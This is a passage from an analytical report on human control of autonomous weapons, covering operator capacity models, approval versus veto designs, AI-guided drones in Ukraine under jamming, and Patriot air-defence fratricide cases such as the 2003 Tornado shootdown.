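If the operator says yes to every object, *h* and *f* both equal 1, and the gain from a veto design is zero. The army has paid for a trained person, a screen and perhaps a radio link that do not change what the weapon does.

In an approval design, such an operator does affect the outcome, but only through late answers. In the drone example at *s* = 0.9, the check loses 0.04 per object. In the crisis it gains 20 because the battery does not fire half the time, so a switch that blocked half the shots at random would do as well.

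Operators can come to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews experiments on people who control several unmanned vehicles. In one experiment, by Dunlap, software proposed targets and routes for simulated combat drones, and the operator could accept, reject or replace each plan. The proposals were usually right, and operators got used to accepting them. At the higher levels of automation, they attacked more objects that were not targets, even though the plans required their approval.

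A conscientious operator may also have little to add. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) compares how well a person and a machine can tell a real signal from a false one. Once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's modelled share of responsibility for the outcome falls below 20 per cent. A person with mediocre eyesight can still contribute a lot if the machine is much worse. Better recognition software therefore weakens the case for asking a person to judge the same picture, but it has less effect on the case for asking someone with other information, such as where friendly troops have moved.

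### How many vehicles one operator can handle

The chance of a timely answer also depends on how many weapons each operator supervises. Armies hope to have one person supervise many drones, but in Ukraine it still takes several people to operate one drone. Researchers on human-robot interaction estimate how many robots one person can supervise using a measure called fan-out, which they developed for ground robots.

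Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the share of a person's attention that one robot demands. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its last instruction. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working acceptably again. The formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

A drone that can operate unattended for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help takes up one-sixth of its operator's time, so one operator can handle six such drones. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used the same reasoning to work out how many robots one person can manage and which mixtures of robots are feasible.

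Six is an optimistic figure, because it assumes that each drone gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that people solve complex problems one at a time. A second drone in trouble must queue while the operator deals with the first. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed the trouble, which they call a loss of situation awareness. They added this waiting time to the interaction time:

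fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Adding 30 seconds of waiting to the 20 seconds of help each drone needs brings the total to 50 seconds, and the operator can handle three drones instead of six. Cummings and Mitchell present even this corrected figure as an upper limit, not a forecast. They also cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. Under the original formula, the operator is busy all the time, so a 70 per cent limit would reduce the six drones to about four, before counting any waiting.

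Adding vehicles also makes each one harder to handle. The operator has to choose which vehicle to help next, work out what is happening to it, plan a response and enter the command. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that working out what is happening does most to limit how many robots one operator can control, however capable the robots are. Software can choose the next vehicle for the operator, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement, and in a windstorm keeps showing trees in the car park.

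### What the experiments found

*Fan-out*, a 2004 study by Olsen and Wood, measured how many robots one person could keep usefully moving. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes, each using 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. On average, players kept about 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 when they bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 when they planned a route around them. In a maze with fewer obstacles, players kept 9.1 of the route-planning robots moving.

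Ordinary details of the set-up changed these numbers considerably. A lower-resolution display, which forced players to scroll, cut the figure for the route-planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0. In another test, making the bouncing robots five times faster cut it from 4.4 to 1.6 because they ran into trouble sooner. Greater speed has the same drawback in a weapon that needs guidance along the way.

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing a robot at random and waiting for it to get stuck. This consistently overestimated how long players would leave a robot alone. Players stepped in when they saw a dead end coming, and they often gave robots short, safe goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) built this into the formula by separating how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can.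 In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots an operator could handle, and their own model implies that the shortfall grows as the gap between those two times widens. An army that wants more drones per operator may therefore have to improve the drones and also show operators what the drones can do.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by contrast, finds through mathematics and simulation that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as the usual fan-out estimate. The order in which robots get attention, and how much their needs vary, can both change the maximum. This finding is compatible with the 2025 result if good scheduling makes larger teams possible but human misjudgement keeps operators from reaching that limit.

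The experiment by Cummings and Mitchell most closely resembles a military strike. Twelve people, nine of them active-duty officers or in officer training, each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. None had flown drones in operations. Each person used one of four kinds of software support, with three people assigned to each kind. They completed two 30-minute sessions with either 7 or 13 events that forced them to change the plan. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired when the rules of engagement were met, but the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action.

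Including the waiting times lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by between 36 and 67 per cent in the busier sessions. Operators not realising that a drone needed them accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. The reduction was smallest for the veto design but still 36 per cent, so automating the shots didn't keep operators aware of everything else. Operators did worst with software that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

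*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an earlier report on this work, includes a result that matters more for weapons. The veto design performed best on several measures, but its drones also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. In the strike model's terms, operators effectively answered "yes" more often, including when they should have answered "no". Three people in each group is too few to measure this effect reliably, so the result is only a warning, but counting drones per operator would not have revealed it.

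### Does a veto design let one person control more?

The 2007 review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues gathered the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in each of several simulations. It found that capacity levelled off at four or five when the operator approved mission decisions and had some automated help with navigation. The next jump, to between 8 and 12, came only with veto designs for navigation or mission decisions, according to the review. Its own coding of the studies supports a different reading:

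| Simulated task | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones with an autopilot | Approval | By hand | 2 |
| Drones, in work by Ruff and colleagues | Approval or veto | Approval | 4 |
| Combat drones, in Dunlap's work | Approval | Approval | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Approval | Choice of options, or approval | 5 |
| Munitions searching a wide area | Fully automatic | Approval or veto | 8 |
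| Air traffic control | Veto | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Fully automatic | Approval | 12 |

The highest figure, 12 missiles, came from a study in which the operator still approved mission decisions. In the studies with 8 and 12 weapons, nobody had to navigate. According to the review, these were one-way weapons with little time or fuel for anything beyond choosing goals. An army could therefore plausibly get much of the gain by automating the flying and having a person approve the strike. The evidence is too weak to settle this, because the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards to studies designed for other purposes, and most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable.

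Direct comparisons of the approval and veto designs have produced conflicting results. In experiments described in the review, Ruff and colleagues found that approval gave better performance, awareness and trust than veto when operators controlled up to four drones. Cummings and Mitchell found that the veto design did better on several measures. The difference may come from the pace of the task, since approving every action is easy when little is happening but hard when an operator must answer four drones at once. It may also depend on how the researchers scored mistaken attacks.

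One person can supervise many more vehicles if they don't have to supervise each one individually. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied field exercises that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran at US Army urban training sites. One swarm commander used 100 robots of different kinds and completed the missions, although the commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. In Adams's account, reported by Oregon State University, commanders selected a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, as a quarterback does in American football, rather than driving the vehicles.

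A commander can control a swarm of 100 robots by setting its area and task and by stopping it when necessary, but checking each strike is a very different job. If each robot found one target in ten minutes and each check took 20 seconds, the commander would need more than half an hour to check all 100 targets. The commander could perhaps examine a few doubtful ones, but the force would have to rely on preset limits or more operators for the rest.

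Workload can also change suddenly as drones arrive or drop out. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked them which colour of drone had vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when eight or more were added and improved when eight or more were removed. The participants were members of the public doing an artificial task online, so the numbers don't transfer to a drone crew. Hunt and colleagues also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical, because the limit varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

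### What both models leave out

The strike model treats the chance of a timely answer as fixed, and fan-out treats a late answer as lost performance regardless of the target. In practice, the operator's workload affects the chance of a timely answer. Suppose a target stays exposed for 45 seconds and the operator needs 20 seconds to decide. The answer arrives in time if there is no queue, but five seconds too late if the request first waits 30 seconds. Giving an operator more drones can thus turn an approval requirement from a benefit into a loss, even with the same link and software. A hurried operator will probably also make worse decisions, which changes *h* and *f*.

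Average workload can also be misleading because targets often appear together, as when a column of vehicles leaves a wood or a salvo of missiles arrives. An operator who is idle for most of an hour may be overloaded during the one minute when every weapon needs a decision.

A more serious omission is Scharre's worry that one fault could repeat across many weapons. If 100 strikes each have an independent 10 per cent chance of hitting a wrong target, the expected number of wrong strikes is 10. The expected number is also 10 if the weapons share a flaw that gives a 10 per cent chance that all 100 strikes go wrong and a 90 per cent chance that none do. The strike model therefore scores the two cases equally, but a commander would prefer the first, because an army can absorb ten scattered mistakes more easily than a massacre of its own troops. Halting the attack after the first bad strike is also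 worth far more when the mistakes share a cause, because it prevents 99 others. The calculation above therefore undervalues control wherever many weapons run the same software.

Neither model accounts for the enemy's actions, either. Decoys lower *p*, and an enemy who learns what operators tend to refuse can disguise real targets to resemble it. Jamming lowers *s*, and the enemy will jam hardest where an attack would hurt most. The average *s* over a whole campaign could therefore be well above the break-even point even though approvals fail to arrive for the most important targets.

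## Strike drones under jamming

In Ukraine, the most valuable targets have jammers beside them. A drone may also lose radio contact with its pilot when it dives behind a hill or a building. Both armies have looked for ways around these problems. They can replace the radio link with a cable, let software fly the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen, or let software choose the target as well.

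### How the link fails

The video that guides the pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone can arrive two to three seconds late, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with drone makers. With a two-second delay, a truck driving at 50 km/h is almost 30 metres ahead of where it appears to be. Pilots can allow for this more easily when they chase a truck from behind than when it drives towards the drone or across its path.

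A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies that drones use, which drowns out the pilot's commands or the satellite navigation signal. Russian forces use portable jammers that protect a valuable vehicle or position out to about 200 or 300 metres, and large generator-powered ones that cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jamming also disrupts Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's Unmanned Systems Forces.

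Where terrain blocks the signal, crews can extend the link with relays, but they don't always have one in the right place. Some drones can hold their height, speed and direction in jammed areas until the signal returns. This can save the drone, but it doesn't help the pilot hit a target inside the jammed area.

### The cost in operators

Even when the link works, relying on it puts people at risk. An FPV attack takes three to six people, who are usually close enough to the front for the enemy to reach, and their radio signals help the enemy find them.

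In the summer of 2024 Russia set up Rubicon, an organisation built largely around this weakness. It tests new drones, trains pilots and hunts Ukrainian drone crews. RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops* counted seven known units of about 130 to 150 people each in spring 2025, and Forces News later put the whole organisation at around 5,000. Its specialists locate operators by intercepting their signals. Since February 2025 Rubicon has systematically attacked crews who fly drones from well behind the front line.

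In the most quoted account of the damage, Rob Lee, a military analyst and former US Marine officer, told RFE/RL that one Ukrainian brigade had reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week. The brigade is unnamed and the week was presumably exceptionally bad, so the figure doesn't show a typical loss rate. Other accounts also describe heavy losses. A battalion commander in Ukraine's 93rd Brigade told CNN, in a report carried by ABC 17 News, that his unit lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment within a week of Rubicon's arrival.

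The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reports that Rubicon published videos of 31 strikes in January 2025, 1,016 in June and 2,246 in November, though the newspaper could not verify each one. Part of the increase may reflect publicity rather than more strikes. Figures from LostArmour, a pro-Kremlin tracking site, suggest that more than a quarter of Rubicon's strikes hit drones and another 15 per cent hit radar, communications and electronic warfare equipment.

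A Ukrainian operator quoted in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) said that a drone is easy to replace but a pilot is not. Ukraine can spare few people, since many of its front-line units are at only 50 to 60 per cent of full strength, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. Mykhailo Fedorov, as defence minister, said that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". His near-term aim was to let them fly drones from anywhere in Ukraine. A pilot in Kyiv would be much safer from the Russian unit, Rubicon, but would probably still depend on antennas and internet terminals near the front, which Rubicon also attacks.

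### Three ways round the jammer

| Method | What a person still controls | What a person gives up | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | The target, the course and whether to abort, until impact | Nothing, while the cable holds | Range, warhead weight, broken cables, a trained pilot for each drone |
| Terminal guidance | The individual target, and the course up to the handover | Correcting or aborting the attack once jamming cuts the link | An onboard computer, and choosing the target from further away |
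| Independent target selection | The type of target, the place and the time of launch | The choice of the individual target, and any correction after launch | Wrong or wasted strikes that nobody can stop, and little evidence afterwards |

### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin cable as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. Braszko (2025) adds in *Fiber Optic Drones*, a guide for US soldiers, that the picture is clearer than over radio, which makes it easier to tell a real vehicle from an inflatable decoy. Crews can also fly many of these drones in a small area without signal interference. A drone can land beside a road, switch off its engines and wait for a vehicle while the pilot stays in control.

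Russia first used fibre-optic drones on a large scale in August 2024, against the Ukrainian force that had crossed into the Kursk region and depended on a single supply road. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, an unprecedented ratio. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the cable, because the better link arrived together with better crews. Lee gives much of the credit for the campaign to Rubicon, which flies fibre-optic drones.

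Ukraine soon copied the idea. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that the defence ministry's procurement agency supplied the military with 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, and with more than 92 per cent as many again by April 2026. Buying on this scale shows that Ukraine is willing to spend heavily to keep a pilot in control until impact.

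The fibre-optic cable also limits what a drone can carry and how it can fly. A bigger spool leaves less weight for explosives. A drone that circles an object may snap its cable, and a long cable drags on the drone and makes it harder to steer. In Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025), one Ukrainian operator gave the usual range as 10 to 20 kilometres. Some units had reached 32 kilometres, but only by flying low and straight. By early 2026, a Ukrainian unit had a model that could reach about 40 kilometres.

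Fibre-optic drones need specially trained pilots, who are scarce. The Institute for the Study of War reports that a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv observed the Russians opposite still relying largely on radio drones because they lacked trained operators. The cable can also expose the crew. It gives off almost no signal for Rubicon to detect, but it glints in the light, and several cables leading back to one spot reveal a launch site. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* describes a Ukrainian unit that traced the cables to a Russian drone base and struck it.

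Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2026 that fibre prices had also risen and fluctuated by a factor of two to six, and it began adjusting its contracts so that manufacturers on fixed prices could keep delivering. According to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber Optic*, fibre-optic drones are not nearly as cost-effective as they were three years earlier.

### Terminal guidance

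With terminal guidance, a pilot who finds a truck flips a switch, a red box appears around the truck on the screen, and the software takes over steering. If the link survives, some systems let the pilot make small corrections, for example towards thinner armour.

A pilot can choose the target before jamming cuts the link, mainly because the drone can lock on from outside the jammer's range. CSIS found that drones in combat could recognise and lock on to a target from about a kilometre away on average, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. A portable jammer reaches 200 or 300 metres. The drone can cross that distance on its own, and at 100 km/h, 300 metres takes about 11 seconds.

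Those seconds can matter. The F-15E crew over Serbia in 1999 recognised a church on their screen 12 seconds before impact. But a pilot who has already picked out a particular truck is less likely to learn something new about the target than a crew given only coordinates. The pilot now also has to choose from further away, often through a cheap, low-resolution analogue camera, which makes decoys more convincing and is probably a more common problem. Terminal guidance also does little against a large jammer that covers the whole area, because the pilot may never see a target to choose.

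The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module for FPV drones that costs about $50 to $100. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day, which helps an army whose enemy targets its experienced pilots. The crew still has to work near the front, because someone must fly the drone to within sight of the target.

Russia and Ukraine have been working on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted that year. According to Trench Art, large-scale use of the technology began in 2025 on short-range FPVs and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold during 2026 (Defense Daily, *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes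 Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*).

### Where the 70 to 80 per cent comes from

The March 2025 CSIS study estimates that AI raises these drones' hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Articles about the drones often repeat this figure (e.g. Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS says that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the numbers were correct, but the companies it interviewed included makers of guidance modules, who have an interest in a high number.

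The study's figures are not fully consistent. It reports that guidance makes a strike "three to four times" more likely to succeed, but a rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent would be a 3.5- to 8-fold improvement. Elsewhere it gives a success rate of 10–15 per cent for most cheap FPV missions and 30–50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. For a skilled pilot, reaching 70–80 per cent would be only a 1.4- to 2.7-fold improvement. Kirichenko (2025) uses the higher baseline, describing a rise from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent.

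"Success" is also loosely defined here. Operators expected the guided drones of the time to hit within a "reasonable radius", so a drone might reach a tank but miss the part it had to hit to destroy it.

Better numbers for 2026 are hard to find. Ukraine's defence ministry recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). That total can't be turned into a hit rate without the number of drones launched. The count comes from a scheme that awards units points for each confirmed hit, which gives them more reason to record hits than misses. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) still described FPV quadcopters as struggling to be reliably effective, and called the data fragmentary.

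The ministry and Brave1, its defence technology accelerator, have also run large trials of guided FPVs. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. A trial like this can produce a real hit rate because every drone faces the same task, but the rate would apply only to a test range, where the vehicle's crew isn't trying to avoid being hit.

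The module may be worth buying even if it improves the hit rate by far less than CSIS estimates. The Cipher Brief says that one-way attack drones can cost as little as $400. At that price, a $100 module adds a quarter to the cost of each drone, so it lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than a quarter, say from 15 per cent to 19.

The estimate offers much less support for removing people from target selection, although it sometimes appears in that debate. In the guidance that CSIS describes, the operator confirms the target before the software steers the drone over the last stretch. The improvement comes from better steering and from not needing the link at the end, so there is no reason to assume that letting the software choose the target would increase it.

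### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine reportedly tried that around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The story came out only in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told it to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

Ten quadcopters flew to the front in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". They had no connection to an operator, sent back no video, and searched for and attacked targets on their own. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

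It is hard to tell whether this was a good result. If one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, that accounts for about three of the ten. The other seven may have missed, hit the same targets again, attacked something worthless or found nothing. Ten piloted drones might have done better or worse in the same place. A single test with no comparison also can't show the military advantage of keeping humans in the loop, although one academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the attack must have done so.

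Ars Technica and Tom's Hardware, the latter following New Scientist, both describe the mission as a one-time test. Ukrainian policy is probably a large part of the reason it was a one-off. Ukraine bans its drones from fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, and officially it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Other officials at the press event indicated the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rules. The account of the test rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. Kyiv has not confirmed it and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

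### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

There is more physical evidence for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation of the attack.

The drone that struck the city was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model, flying in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and investigators found small Nvidia computers inside them, of a kind that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer in the one that struck the city was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see the terrain images it used to stay on course and code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack.

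Operators apparently sent a Russian drone to a particular petrol station and left it to pick out a propane tank when it arrived. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a nearby building and blew up before reaching a tank. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths.

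Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in the story. But reporters photographed computers from the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product. The missing antennas, the radio silence and the code are consistent with one another, so the main finding seems sound.

The attack was a failure of steering, though it is often described as a machine choosing whom to kill. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim". A pilot with a working picture might have flown round the building and hit the tank, which could have killed more people. The drone wasted its warhead, and its Russian operators had no means of correcting it. They may not have known why it failed, while the Ukrainians, who had the wreckage, could read its target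 list.

### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

A 2026 CSIS analysis says that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on the drone itself, not even Russia with its V2U, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". CSIS seems to use different standards for full autonomy in the two statements.

The stricter definition describes a drone that, given only a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike. The Molniya at Zaporizhzhia fell well short of this, because people had chosen its destination and loaded its route. The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut went to an area that people had picked, and this was a single test rather than fielded use.

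The US definition of an autonomous weapon requires much less. The weapon only has to select and attack its own targets. If the accounts are accurate, the quadcopters met this definition, and so did the Molniya, since nobody had picked the individual tank. The V2U would also meet it if it works as CSIS describes. So armed forces have used autonomous weapons of this kind in combat, at least in trials, but no drone that needs only a goal has appeared yet.

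Counting such weapons is difficult because the same drone can work either way. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade has described using Bumblebee drones, which can fly with or without a pilot and have software that picks out a target and locks on to it, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but operators may still have approved the targets. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military officials maintain that people still make the decisions on lethal force. If that isn't true of the Hornet, drones already select targets independently far more often than the public cases suggest.

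According to Meduza, armies have so far used machine vision at scale only at the end of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Both sides are testing greater autonomy. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Fedorov has said Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea.

### What pilots could do without

Pilots turned out not to need to steer continuously. They gave up steering for the last stretch of the flight because jamming, delay and nerves most often spoiled that part, and a cheap computer did it at least as well. They also gave up the chance to abort in the final seconds, which was a real loss, though jamming had often already prevented them from aborting.

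Armies have found it harder to let the drone choose the target, and local jamming has given them little reason to do so. The break-even result for approval designs depended on whether the operator's answer arrives in time. Terminal guidance doesn't improve the link, but it lets the operator decide earlier, while the link still works. The army then gets most of the benefit of autonomy and keeps a person who can recognise a decoy, or who has just heard that friendly troops have moved into the target area.

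A person can choose a fixed target even earlier. A refinery won't move during the flight, so little is lost by choosing it the day before. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide along the border, and they follow a planned route that usually has more than 1,000 waypoints. One of these drones, the Lyutyi, reportedly accounts for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. A Lyutyi operator told CSIS that he usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages before a mission. However, the drone's final approach was mainly manual when CSIS described it.

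The case for letting drones select their own targets is strongest when the target is moving and beyond the reach of any link, such as a supply truck far behind the front. No one can pick out the truck before launch or see it afterwards. If the road carries almost only military traffic, choosing the road and the hour might be enough control. There is hardly any public evidence on how well drones select such targets. The Bakhmut test is the closest example, and it ended with people sending piloted drones to find out what had happened.

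Operator losses may push armies further toward autonomy than hit rates do. Terminal guidance makes each pilot more effective but leaves the crew where Russia's Rubicon unit can find it. A drone that needs no pilot after launch lets the crew leave at once and transmit nothing. Ukraine can protect its pilots and keep them choosing targets if it can fly its drones reliably from distant cities. But if Rubicon keeps destroying the antennas this requires, Ukraine will have to either keep losing pilots or let software choose the targets.

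## Air and missile defence

An air-defence crew usually works close to its launchers, so an enemy can't easily jam the connection between them. But the crew has little time to decide, because a missile may arrive within a minute of appearing on radar, and an attacker can send many at once. The military case for letting a weapon fire without approval is therefore strongest in air defence. However, air-defence crews have shot down friendly aircraft and airliners, sometimes when the weapon fired automatically and sometimes after a person decided to shoot.

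### Seconds to decide

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, found that several short-range systems need only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The following example uses that figure, but its other numbers are invented.

Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres a second, and the ship's radar detects it 15 kilometres away. The ship's interceptors fly at 600 metres a second and must hit the missile before it comes within 3 kilometres. An operator needs ten seconds to check a target.

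| Seconds after detection | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The radar detects the missile 15 km away |
| 6 | The system is ready, and fires now if it needs no approval |
| 16 | The operator finishes checking, and an approval design fires now |
| 21 | An interceptor fired at 6 seconds reaches the missile, about 9 km from the ship |
| 27 | An interceptor fired at 16 seconds reaches the missile, about 7 km from the ship |
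| 35 | The last useful moment to fire |
| 50 | The missile hits the ship |

An operator has enough time to approve a shot if only one missile is coming and the first interceptor hits it. If the interceptor misses, the automatic system has about 14 seconds left to fire again, while the system that requires approval has about eight, which is too short for another ten-second check. If eight missiles appear together, a single operator can approve shots at two of them in time, and the third approval comes one second late. If a missile is twice as fast, the last useful moment to fire comes at 15 seconds, before the operator has finished checking one target.

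Some systems let a person intervene after launch instead. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, lets its operators abort an interceptor in flight. In the example, an interceptor fired automatically takes about 15 seconds to reach its target, so the operator could do the ten-second check during its flight. Aborting would waste an interceptor, but the check would not delay the launch.

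Software can also identify targets more easily here than in ground combat, at least when the targets are ballistic missiles. These descend steeply and much faster than aircraft, so a computer can usually recognise them from their speed and path. Cruise missiles are harder to distinguish because they fly more like aircraft.

Hawley (2017) wrote in *Patriot Wars* that intercepting ballistic missiles is too complex and quick for a person to take part directly. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and was generally wary of automation. But he warned that operators who distrust the software too much can also make a defence fail, because a large salvo may overwhelm them.

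### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot is an approval design in semi-automatic mode and a veto design in automatic mode. Its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier American system meant to stop warheads at the edge of space in the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Safeguard was unlikely to encounter friendly aircraft at that altitude, but they are common at the lower altitudes where Patriot operates. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning that it is unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

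That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was very confident in it after the war, but the evidence was poor. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. According to Bode and Watts, a congressional report put the true figure below 9 per cent. Anecdotal reports also described near misses with friendly aircraft.

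Hawley warned about the risks of automatic operation in a 1992 paper and argued with the people developing the Patriot system and its training, but did not persuade them. The Army later reduced both the experience of its Patriot crews and the training it gave them.

### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio signal known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

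The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, attributes the launch to the crew, so a person was apparently in the loop. Bode and Watts quote Scharre, who later described the person who made the decision as a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

The crew had little information that could have contradicted the software. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it.

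The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was one of a pair, and the other aircraft's IFF was working. A crew that knew this would have been more likely to overrule the software.

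Even without better information, the crew could have waited. The RAF board found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the jet's path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Waiting was also dangerous, since a real anti-radiation missile might have destroyed the radar and killed the crew. US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

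### The US Navy F-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders looked for a way to add a second check before each shot while keeping automatic mode. Batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could choose a target but couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

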